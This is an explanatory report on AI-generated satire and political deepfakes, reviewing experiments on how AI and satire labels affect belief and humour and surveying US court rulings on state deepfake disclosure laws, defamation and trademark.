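The closest case to an AI tool repeating AI-generated satire as fact involved a fictional company website that nobody presented as a joke. In ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), Justin Elliott describes checking a Texas businessman's oil storage firm just before publishing an investigation. The firm's website, apparently made with a $2.99-a-month AI website builder, claimed more than 850 employees and six global hubs. When Elliott searched for an award the firm claimed to have won, Google's AI Overview named it among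 the "recent notable recipients", which seemed to confirm the claim. He and his colleagues also looked up the firm's Texas phone numbers and found them listed for a taxi service, an obstetrician's office and a baklava caterer.

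## What labels do to belief and to the humour

Justin Elliott looked up a company's phone numbers to check its website, but few readers will do the same. A label is supposed to save them that work. Since 2023, researchers have tested AI labels on tens of thousands of people, mostly with true and false news and rarely with jokes. The evidence on how labels affect belief is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how they affect humour.

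### Why a joke may need two labels

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested AI labels on social media posts that mixed real and generated pictures with true and false claims. One post combined an AI-generated picture with the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the television series *Wednesday*. Another combined a real photograph with the false claim that somebody had seen an unknown species in Chernobyl. An accurate AI label would go on only the first post, so a reader who took the label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true" would be wrong about both.

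Jokes cause the same difficulty. A satire label would have suited the doctored photograph in the Palantir advert, but an AI label might not have. The Energym advert could carry both labels.

A satire label can also leave viewers unsure which parts of a video are real, because satirists often use genuine footage and quotations. Viewers of Christopher Kohls's version of the Kamala Harris advert could tell from its "parody" label that he was joking, but they needed the AI notice to learn that the voice was an imitation.

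### What readers infer from the wording

Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked people in several countries which kinds of content various labels described. According to MIT Sloan, most participants understood reasonably well what "AI" meant. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" most strongly with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. Labelling a parody "manipulated" therefore comes close to accusing its maker of deceit, while "AI-generated" is fairly neutral.

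Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues measured how such wordings affect belief in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025). In October 2023, they showed each of 3,223 Americans a post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. Some participants saw no label, and the rest saw a small banner under the image with one of four wordings. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated, distracting task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim. A second experiment in December, with 4,356 people, also tested combining a notice about AI with a warning that the image could mislead people.

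Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan ran a similar experiment with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025 (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). Each person saw twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events had happened. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images carried one.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

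| Experiment | Wording | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | "False" | −0.23 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, December 2023 | "Misleading" and "AI-generated" together | −0.34 |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, April 2025 | "AI-generated" | −0.27 |
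| Pawelczyk and colleagues, April 2025 | "Misleading" | −0.28 |

These effects are modest. If people's answers follow a bell curve, a change of −0.14 moves the average person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a change of −0.34 to about its 37th. "Manipulated" lowered belief more than "AI-generated" did among the Americans. In Germany the two wordings worked equally well, perhaps because the text accompanying "Misleading" also mentioned artificial intelligence.

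Wittenberg and colleagues also found that participants, on average, considered every label at least somewhat helpful for judging whether the content was true, even "AI-generated", which gives no information about that. Participants who treated that label as a warning were right only because every image in the experiment was misleading.

Research on satire labels is older and much scarcer. In 2019 R. Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen compared several warnings on false Facebook posts. A notice that the publisher described itself as humorous worked better than a notice that fact-checkers or other users disputed the post. Garrett suspected that the humour notice worked because it explained why someone would publish a false story, which readers may otherwise wonder about.

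His explanation is plausible, but the notices also came from different sources. Readers can more easily dismiss a fact-checker as biased than a publisher that admits its own story is invented. A platform that labels somebody else's post as satire might not get the same result as a publisher that labels its own.

Two experiments came closer to testing labels on AI satire. Their 2,808 American participants watched deepfake parodies of politicians with opposing positions on climate change, and some of the videos opened with an AI disclaimer. The disclaimer significantly affected how people understood the videos and whether they recognised the parody. But the disclaimer was about AI, so the experiments did not show whether the word "parody" would have worked better.

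No published experiment seems to have compared "parody" with "satire", but the two words might well lead readers to different conclusions. "Parody" suggests an imitation, so it should help someone looking at a fake Nike advert realise that Nike didn't make it. "Satire" suggests criticism, and could leave the same person wondering whether Nike was making fun of itself. Neither word helps a reader who doesn't know it, and the Pumpkin Empress's note, "this never happened", is plainer than both.

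### Doubt about true content

A label that lowers belief in a false story may also lower belief in a true one. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed almost 2,000 Americans 16 headlines each, half of them true. ChatGPT had written half of the headlines, and people the rest. Depending on the group, participants saw no labels, AI labels on all or some of ChatGPT's headlines, AI labels on some of the human-written ones as well, or the label "False" on the false headlines. Half of the participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and the other half rated their own willingness to share them.

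The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for "False", so participants evidently didn't think the two labels meant the same thing. But the AI label lowered ratings about as much for true headlines as for false ones, and it also lowered them for human-written headlines mistakenly labeled as AI-generated.

In a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi explained the label to some participants. The label had no significant effect on ratings from people who learned that AI had only polished a journalist's text or written a first draft. It lowered ratings from people who learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. An unexplained label lowered ratings by about as much, so people assume that AI did everything when the label isn't explained.

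That assumption is unfair to satirists who write their own scripts. The YouTube account DangerousAI discloses that only its voices are AI, which is more accurate than the label "AI-generated". But its notice is much longer, so people scrolling past may not read it.

AI labels likewise reduced belief in true posts in two experiments with 11,044 people, reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*. But in *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images made people think that humans had been less involved in creating them, but did not change how true people thought the images were. The Debrief describes an experiment in which more than 400 people read short science posts written by GPT-4 in the style of the Chinese platform Sina Weibo. An AI label made the true posts seem less credible and the false ones more credible. This experiment was small compared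 with the others, but it suggests that an AI label may not always work as a warning.

Doubt about true content matters for satire because most satire starts from something true. Donald Trump did propose to turn Gaza into a resort. A viewer who took an AI label on the "Trump Gaza" video to mean "false" might conclude that the proposal was invented too.

People can also doubt a genuine picture that has no label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some of the photographs were credited, and some of the AI images were labelled. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed on average. Participants later remembered the picture's origin poorly, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Demand for the newsletter was about ten percentage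 points lower among those who believed the picture was AI, even when it was authentic. The belief may not have caused all of that difference, since people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it of using AI.

### The implied truth effect

Warnings on some false items can also make people more inclined to believe the items without warnings, presumably because they assume that somebody has checked those too. This is called the implied truth effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues that found it with fact-check labels on headlines. Belief in unlabelled headlines rose by about a third as much as belief in labelled ones fell.

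The German experiment found a weaker version of this effect with pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered the perceived authenticity of an AI image by about 0.09. Having seen a label raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations. If that increase applied fully to fakes, about five unlabelled fakes would cancel out the benefit of labelling one. A platform that labelled fewer than roughly one fake in six would then increase overall belief in fakes.

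That calculation is probably too pessimistic. When Pawelczyk and colleagues separated the unlabelled images, the increase was 0.024 for real photographs and only 0.011 for AI images, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. If the extra trust goes mainly to real photographs, it isn't a problem, but the experiment was too small to establish whether it does.

The other evidence is mixed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found limited evidence of this effect, and Altay and Gilardi found none in either of their headline experiments. The effect may be stronger for pictures than for text.

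Satire labels could have the same side effect. If a platform labelled posts from The Onion but missed those from a new satirical page, readers used to the labels might take the new page's jokes for news. Researchers have yet to test this.

### More suspicion without better judgement

People who reject more false posts after seeing labels have not necessarily become better at spotting them, because they may be rejecting more of everything. Psychologists separate the two possibilities with a measure of discernment called d′ ("d-prime"):

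d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here, rejecting a false item is a hit, and rejecting a true item is a false alarm. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of one half gives 0, and a smaller one gives a negative number. A reader who rejects true and false items at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

Suppose readers reject 60% of false items and 10% of true ones without labels. Their discernment, measured by d′, is 0.253 − (−1.282), or about 1.53. With labels, they reject 75% of false items and 20% of true ones, so d′ is 0.674 − (−0.842), or about 1.52. They have become more suspicious of both true and false items, but their discernment is practically the same.

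The extra suspicion helps only if enough of the items are false. If half of them are, the share of correct judgements rises from 75% to 77.5%. If only one in ten is false, the share falls from 87% to 79.5%, because out of 1,000 items, readers would catch 15 more false ones but wrongly reject 90 more true ones.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured d′ in a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union in April 2025. They counted true claims that people believed as hits, which gives the same d′. Each participant judged 24 posts, six for each combination of real or AI-generated picture and true or false claim. One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct label on every AI image. For a third group, the labelling was wrong on one in three posts.

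Average discernment (d′) was 0.47 in the group without labels and 0.41 in the groups with them. The drop was tiny and barely statistically significant, but the labels clearly didn't improve discernment.

These participants became more suspicious of some posts and less suspicious of others, rather than more suspicious overall like the readers in the invented example. They correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims when the AI image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether the claim was true.

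The shortcut could not help them much in this survey, because half of the claims with AI images were true. It would work better in a feed where most realistic AI images accompany false claims.

About three-quarters of the participants who had seen the labels still wanted them on real platforms. But participants did not entirely trust the labels. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67.3% thought they had noticed an AI image without one.

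### Whether a label spoils the joke

People can find a joke funny even when they know in advance that it is one. Regular readers of The Onion laugh at stories they know are satire, and audiences laugh at comedians they have paid to see. The common objection that labels spoil the joke is stronger for deadpan satire, where part of the pleasure is the moment when a plausible report turns out to be impossible. A large notice at the top would take that moment away.

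*A funny companion* (2025) found no evidence that people find a joke less funny when they think it came from AI. Participants rated humorous and ordinary material that the researchers attributed to either a human or an AI. The humorous material scored 1.94 points higher than the ordinary material when people thought it came from an AI, and 1.63 points higher when they thought it came from a human. The difference between these two figures was not statistically significant.

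Admitting to being a machine can even help an AI's comedy. Participants in *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), a study of online AI stand-up comedy, praised jokes that described human behaviour from a machine's point of view. One liked that the AI "wasn't pretending to be human". Others found the jokes monotonous when the AI kept complaining about how people treated it.

These results apply only loosely to fake adverts and speeches. An AI stand-up act can make its artificial origin part of the joke, but a parody of a vice president depends on the likeness, and a label interrupts the imitation. Even so, in focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their survey, people said using AI for humorous pictures could make a good impression. They were more disapproving of AI in news and advertising.

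There is even less evidence on satire labels. No experiment appears to have shown people the same AI parody with and without the word "satire" and asked how funny it was. The over-explained jokes that lost in *HumorGen* are only weak evidence about labels, because a label can identify a joke without explaining why it is funny.

There is more evidence on sharing, though it conflicts. In both experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the plain "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share, like or comment on a post. The other three wordings in the first experiment made people less willing to share or like it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two 2026 studies, by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and by Carney, Riveros and Tully, in which engagement with AI-labelled content could decline. It points out that this might discourage creators from disclosing their use of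 AI. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people what they would do with a misleading post, so their results don't show how many people would pass on a labelled joke.

A satirist may care more about changing minds than about getting laughs. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Although 94.6% of those shown a label believed it, the labels made no detectable difference to how persuasive the arguments were. This result may not apply to a politician's fake confession, which is worthless as evidence once people know it is fake, whereas a policy argument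 can be sound whoever wrote it.

A satire label could have more effect on persuasion, because people tend to discount a message they regard as a joke. *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* (Droog and Burgers, 2024) reports six experiments with 3,139 people. Humorous satire persuaded people by amusing them and making them less angry, but it also made them less worried and quicker to discount the message. These opposing influences hid any overall effect on attitudes. A prominent satire label might increase the discounting without adding amusement, though the experiments did not test that.

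Comic deepfakes can also correct false beliefs. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes an experiment in which 1,346 people watched one of four videos of Trump. Three were deepfakes in which he retracted his false statements about wind energy, one in a serious tone, one with cutting satire and one with gentler humour. The fourth was a real video about government spending. The funny versions could reduce belief in the misinformation. A label on such a video has to make clear that Trump never made the retraction, without suggesting that the facts about wind energy are also invented.

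### Labels before, during and after a joke

A notice at the start of a video reaches everyone who watches from the beginning, but it is the most likely to spoil a surprise. The deepfake parodies of politicians had their disclaimers at the start. A notice at the end preserves the surprise, but viewers who leave early never see it. A caption that stays on screen avoids both problems if it is legible, though viewers may still overlook it. Some participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues admitted they had missed the banner at first.

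No study seems to have compared these three positions on the same joke while measuring both belief and funniness. Researchers could do this fairly simply by showing people a parody with a notice at the start, throughout, at the end or not at all, then asking whether the event had happened, how funny the video was and whether they would share it. They would also need to let viewers stop watching, since the main weakness of a notice at the end is that people who stop early miss it.

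Research on serious deepfakes suggests that even a label that viewers notice will not remove every effect of a video. Clark and Lewandowsky found in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that deepfakes still influenced people who had received a warning. Petrova (2026) similarly reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that fact-checks reduced belief in deceptive videos of politicians but did not fully repair the politicians' reputations.

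That lasting damage is a reason to remove a deceptive video or limit its spread, as well as label it. It is harder to call the damage a failure of the label when the video is satire, because a satirist who mocks a politician usually hopes viewers will know the speech was a joke and still think less of the politician afterwards.

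## United States law on labelling and liability for AI parody

American law protects mockery of public figures even when it is crude. In 1983 the pornographic magazine Hustler printed a mock Campari advert in which Jerry Falwell, a famous Baptist preacher, described his "first time" as a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the foot of the page labelled the advert a parody. When Falwell sued, the jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the advert as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress.

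The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that award in Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988). It held that a public figure cannot win damages for distress caused by a parody without proving that the parody contains a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court noted that American cartoonists had been savage since "the early cartoon portraying George Washington as an ass", a passage the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California quoted in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

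The law is less settled on parody that people believe for a while than on parody too outlandish to fool anyone, like Hustler's advert. In 2016 Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that copied the name and picture of the police department in Parma, Ohio, and announced, among other things, that the department was discouraging minorities from applying for jobs. When the real department posted a warning about the fake page, Novak copied the warning onto his own page. He also deleted comments saying the page was fake. Police arrested him, and he spent four days in jail. A jury later acquitted him. He then sued, but in 2022 a federal appeals court held that the officers were immune.

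The Onion filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to hear Novak v. City of Parma. The brief was partly a parody, in which The Onion claimed a daily readership of 4.3 trillion. Its serious argument was that parody works by first resembling the real thing. Readers first take it at face value, then notice that something is absurd and laugh partly at their own mistake. The Onion argued that a label at the top would prevent that initial mistake, and that the law should judge a parody by its effect on a reasonable reader, not the most gullible one. The Court declined to take the case in February 2023.

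The Onion's account fits deadpan satire well, but it assumes that readers eventually notice the absurdity. Novak had deleted some of the comments that would have helped them notice, and someone who sees only a cropped repost may never do so.

### What strict scrutiny asks

The First Amendment allows states to punish fraud, defamation and a few other long-established categories of false speech, which usually require proof of actual harm or of a benefit to the liar. But in United States v. Alvarez (2012), which concerned a man who lied about winning a military medal, the Supreme Court refused to treat false speech in general as unprotected.

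When a law restricts speech outside those categories because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Laws rarely pass this test. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group that represents The Babylon Bee, cites a 2025 decision in its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) for the point that the Supreme Court has upheld a restriction on speech under strict scrutiny "only once", in a case about national security.

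A compulsory label is compelled speech, because the state writes a sentence and makes the speaker publish it. Courts treat this with suspicion similar to that for restrictions on speech. Even a true label can change the message, and courts presume that speakers know best what they want to say. Judges are more lenient about factual notices in product adverts, but a federal appeals court still rejected a San Francisco rule that would have required a warning to fill a fifth of each soft-drink advert.

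### California's AB 2839

On 28 July 2024, two days after Christopher Kohls posted his altered Kamala Harris advert and Elon Musk shared it, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". On 17 September he signed two bills. AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election content, and AB 2655 to the large platforms that carried it. Kohls sued over AB 2839 the same day. The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a Californian lawyer who posts political humour, later joined the case, known as Kohls v. Bonta after the state's attorney general.

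AB 2839 made it unlawful to distribute, knowingly and with malice, an election communication containing "materially deceptive content". It defined this as audio or visual media digitally created or altered so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Content that showed a candidate doing or saying something invented also had to be reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Similar rules covered invented scenes of officials, ballots and voting machines that could falsely undermine confidence in an election result. The law applied for 120 days before any election in California and for 60 days afterwards, except that depictions of candidates were covered only before the election. Anybody who received the content could sue a person who distributed or republished it.

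Satire and parody were exempt only if they carried the notice "This [media] has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. The video version of the notice is 64 characters long, including spaces, so if a video's largest caption is 16 characters long and fills the width of the screen, the notice needs at least four lines of the same size. Kohls told the court that the notice would cover his whole picture.

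Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024 with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for a plaintiff who is likely to win. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He left in force only a rule for audio recordings, which required a spoken notice at the start, at the end and every two minutes in between. He considered this requirement reasonable, and wrote that other labelling rules might also be constitutional if they were narrow enough.

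### California's case and the satirists'

California argued that AB 2839 punished only knowing falsehoods that cause real harm, which Alvarez had left states some room to restrict. It said a voter deceived by a forged recording is harmed much as a fraud victim is. In the state's view, the law did not apply to obvious jokes, because no reasonable person would take them for an authentic record, and less obvious ones needed only a label. The state compared that label to the notices that tell voters who paid for a campaign advert, which courts judge by a more lenient test. It added that if the required font was too big, the judge could strike out the font rule and keep the rest of the law.

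California also had evidence of the danger. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice had urged people not to vote. The state's expert testified that deepfakes can change voters' behaviour and damage their trust in elections. He argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for corrections to catch up.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, supported California by comparing voice cloning to impersonating government officials or exploiting someone else's image and likeness, which states already forbid. This comparison describes the complaint about Kohls's video better than defamation does, because plenty of people had called Harris a diversity hire in their own voices, but Kohls made her appear to say it herself. EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those older laws, which do not generally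 let every stranger who receives an imitation sue over it.

The satirists replied that the law covered genuine parody and that the label would ruin it. They also objected that AB 2839 allowed a fake video that made a candidate look heroic but might prohibit one that made the same candidate look foolish. They argued that the phrase "electoral prospects" was too vague, because a fake video of Harris calling for open borders could please some voters and alienate others.

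On 29 August 2025, Mendez agreed with the satirists on almost every point in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections and that political deepfakes threatened that interest. But he found that the state had resorted to censorship without first showing that fact-checking, public education or existing laws would fail.

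His evidence for those alternatives was thin. He relied on an expert for the satirists, who described X's community notes and its chatbot Grok as "scalable solutions". Musk's post of the Harris video still had no community note when ABC News reported on it, and Grok had earlier turned a basketball joke into a report of vandalism. Under strict scrutiny, however, California had the burden of proving that corrections don't work.

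Judge Mendez also had to decide whether AB 2839 covered the plaintiffs' videos. California now said that it did not, because parody does not claim to be authentic. The state had argued earlier that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, and when Mendez asked about the video at the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law applied. Mendez ruled that the law did cover the plaintiffs' videos, because ordinary people had mistaken them for authentic ones. This finding strengthened the satirists' case, but it is in tension with their later argument, quoted in MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, that California had not proved that such content "has ever deceived a single voter".

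Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". This is convincing for a notice that fills the screen but less obviously true of a small one, and Kohls himself had put the word "PARODY" in his title. Mendez refused to save the label requirement by removing the font rule because, with the ban struck down, the remaining requirement would have applied to jokes but not to serious forgeries, which are arguably more harmful. He had left the audio rule in place in 2024, but now rejected it for the similar reason that it applied only to candidates who had made fakes of themselves.

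California did not appeal. The final order bars the state from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, and does not mention anyone else. Another satirist in California would have to rely on the court's reasoning against the whole law or sue for their own order.

### AB 2655 and the platforms

AB 2655 applied to online platforms with at least a million users in California. Platforms had to let residents report deceptive election content, reply to each report within 36 hours, and remove or label content that met the law's definition. The law exempted satire and parody without defining either, so a moderator would have had to recognise a joke quickly, even in a race the moderator might know nothing about.

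In its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), X Corp. asks whether cutting a genuine recording short can make it "materially deceptive" under the law. Its example is a five-second clip that Harris's campaign account posted in August 2024, in which JD Vance said that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union and "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip ended just before he added that this did not apply to him or Donald Trump.

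Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on 5 August 2025, more than three weeks before the judgment on AB 2839 and on a different ground. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, stops states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Publishers decide what to remove and how to present what remains, so a state that penalises a platform for those decisions is treating it as a publisher. Section 230 therefore overrode AB 2655, and Mendez did not decide whether the California law also violated the First Amendment. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 protects. Mendez also left the satirists' own claims undecided.

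California appealed this ruling to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (case 25-6138). It argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice. It says a platform must remove or label what the law covers, does not have to search for it, and is simply obeying a statute. X replies that someone still has to judge whether a reported video is satire, and that every statute can be described as a duty to obey the law. X's argument on the last point seems stronger, because California's reasoning would let a state avoid Section 230 just by passing a statute.

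In January 2026, California asked the court to reinstate AB 2655, and its opponents answered in March. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. If California wins on Section 230, AB 2655 could still fail under the First Amendment, and Alliance Defending Freedom has asked the judges to rule against it on that ground too. If the platforms win on Section 230, the decision will do little for satirists who are sued directly, since Section 230 does not protect people from liability for what they made themselves.

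### Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191, signed in July 2024, carried criminal and civil penalties. It prohibited people from distributing realistic fakes in election messages with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The ban ran from the first working day of February in every even-numbered year until the general election, about nine months later. A disclaimer made the content lawful, but in a video it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as any other text on screen. Anyone who had altered existing footage also had to cite the original. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces much of the decision in Babylon Bee v. Lopez.

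Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down on 30 January 2026. She reasoned much as Mendez had, but compared the alternatives more fully. Hawaii's expert agreed that people with better media skills and political knowledge are less likely to believe deepfakes, and objected mainly that such education would cost more than a ban. Park answered that a state may not restrict speech to save money or effort. Hawaii had also conceded, probably to show that the law was modest, that much of what Act 191 restricted would count as defamation anyway. Park took this as a reason to think that existing law might be enough.

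Hawaii did not appeal. In May 2026 it settled and agreed to pay more than $118,000 in legal fees, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025, later updated).

Minnesota's 2023 law, which has so far survived in court, makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake without the consent of the person shown, shortly before an election and with the aim of hurting a candidate or influencing the result. It has no exception for labelled content. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked a federal court to suspend the law, and the court refused in January 2025. It held that the law did not threaten Kohls, and that he therefore had no standing to sue, because a reasonable person would not believe videos he had openly labelled as parody. Kohls later won in California because people had missed the joke.

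Franson lost her request for an injunction because she had waited 16 months after the law passed to make it. An appeals court upheld that decision on 9 February 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The judges agreed she had standing, according to Law360's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026), but thought her delay undercut any claim of urgency. They did not rule that the law is constitutional. X challenged the law separately in April 2025.

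A 2025 Montana law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated adverts that appear within 60 days of an election and portray a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. Dan Bartel, a former legislator, sent out AI-generated mailers without the disclaimer, and three people or groups complained. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* reports that Chris Gallus, the state's commissioner of political practices, planned to dismiss the complaints because he judged that the mailers were satire and so needed no disclaimer.

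That did not satisfy Bartel's lawyers, because Gallus had promised nothing about future mailers. They work for HLLI, which also represented Kohls, and its *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* argues that the law's vague standards invite politically motivated enforcement. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violates the First Amendment and blocked the state from enforcing it against Bartel and his political committee, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

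| Law | Position after the latest known ruling | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Blocked for the plaintiffs | Free speech and vagueness |
| California, AB 2655 | Blocked for X and Rumble, on appeal | Section 230 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Struck down, no appeal | Free speech and vagueness |
| Minnesota, 2023 law | Still enforceable | Kohls's lack of standing and Franson's delay |
| Montana, 2025 law | Blocked for the plaintiffs for now | Probable violation of free speech |

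These decisions concern only a few of the laws in force. By June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws, 28 of which required some form of disclosure. The Washington Times (2026), citing Public Citizen, had reported in January that more than half of the states had passed such laws, so legislators kept passing them after Mendez ruled against California. Satirists have also kept suing. *Here's Why the Babylon Bee Is Suing New Mexico* (Cassidy, 2026) reports that The Babylon Bee challenged the state's disclaimer law in August 2026. The complaint is again that the label "spoils the joke", according to The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire*.

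### Laws that might survive

None of the free speech rulings comes from an appeals court, so judges in other states can disagree with them. Mendez and Park also objected to particular features of the laws, and a legislature could change some of these.

A state could require a smaller label. Mendez said in 2024 that a narrow labelling rule might be constitutional, but his 2025 judgment makes such a rule difficult to write. A rule that covers satire compels satirists to speak, and if it covers only satire, it leaves out serious forgeries. Exempting satire means that a court or an official has to decide what counts as satire, as Gallus did in Montana. Requiring a short notice, in any legible size, on all realistic election deepfakes would avoid the worst part of the California rule. That requirement would still face strict scrutiny, and the state would need better evidence than anyone has yet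 produced that labels reduce deception without weakening the humour much.

A state could instead prohibit false information about when, where and how to vote. Mendez suggested this, along with a law against falsehoods that interfere with voting or intimidate voters. Such a law would probably cover calls like the ones in New Hampshire, which were California's best example of real harm, and few satirists would need to publish a wrong polling date. Hawaii already had a law of this kind. But it would not cover a forged confession like those in the Partido Popular's video, which misleads voters about a candidate, not about how to vote.

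For forged confessions, Mendez suggested limiting lawsuits to candidates who have suffered actual harm from unprotected false speech. That would bring the law close to defamation law. Lawsuits would also be a slow remedy, since a candidate who loses an election because of a convincing fake may not win in court until long afterward.

### Defamation

To win a defamation case, a person or company must prove that someone published a false statement of fact that damaged their reputation. In satire cases, the dispute is usually about whether the piece states a fact, so courts ask whether a reasonable reader, seeing the whole piece in context, would take it as a claim about real events. Public officials and other public figures must also prove actual malice, which normally means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

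Taken literally, the malice rule would not protect satirists, because they always know their stories are made up. The Texas Supreme Court addressed this problem in New Times v. Isaacks (2004). A Texas judge had sent a 13-year-old to juvenile detention over a violent Halloween story he wrote for school. The Dallas Observer, a weekly newspaper, responded with an invented article saying she had jailed a six-year-old for a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. The article was not labelled as satire, and some readers believed it. The judge and the local district attorney sued.

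The newspaper won. The court held that a reasonable reader would have noticed clues such as a religious group with the initials GOOF, even if some actual readers had not. To decide malice, it asked whether the newspaper knew, or recklessly disregarded, that people could reasonably take the article as fact. This test suits satire because it depends on whether the joke was clear rather than whether the story was true.

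A label helps the maker because it shows a reasonable reader that the events are invented and is evidence that the maker tried to prevent a misunderstanding. A satirist can win without one, as the Dallas Observer did, but its article had a page of text in which to plant clues, and a ten-second video with a cloned voice may have room for none. A nearly invisible notice would presumably help less than a clear one, since a reasonable viewer might not see it. Someone else who removes the label and reposts the video as real has made a new and much more serious claim, and is the more natural person to sue.

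In his 2024 order, Mendez cited New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) for the view that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies about the government. But the same decision lets individual officials sue over deliberate lies about themselves. A realistic video of a named candidate admitting to taking bribes is about an individual, so an American candidate in the Spanish politicians' position would have a plausible claim if viewers could reasonably have believed the video.

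### Trademark

In 2022, a social media account using Eli Lilly's name and logo falsely announced that the company was giving away insulin. A defamation claim would have done little for Eli Lilly, because such an announcement hardly damages a company's reputation. Trademark law offered a stronger claim, since the account used the company's name and logo and infringement depends on whether people are likely to be confused about who made or endorsed something.

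For decades, many courts generally dismissed trademark claims against artistic and humorous works unless the trademark had no artistic relevance to the work or the work explicitly misled people about its source. The Supreme Court narrowed this protection in Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products (2023). VIP sold a dog toy called Bad Spaniels that was shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle and replaced "Old No. 7" with "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet". The Court unanimously held that parodists who use a trademark to brand their own goods get no special protection, and that the ordinary test of whether consumers are likely to be confused applies.

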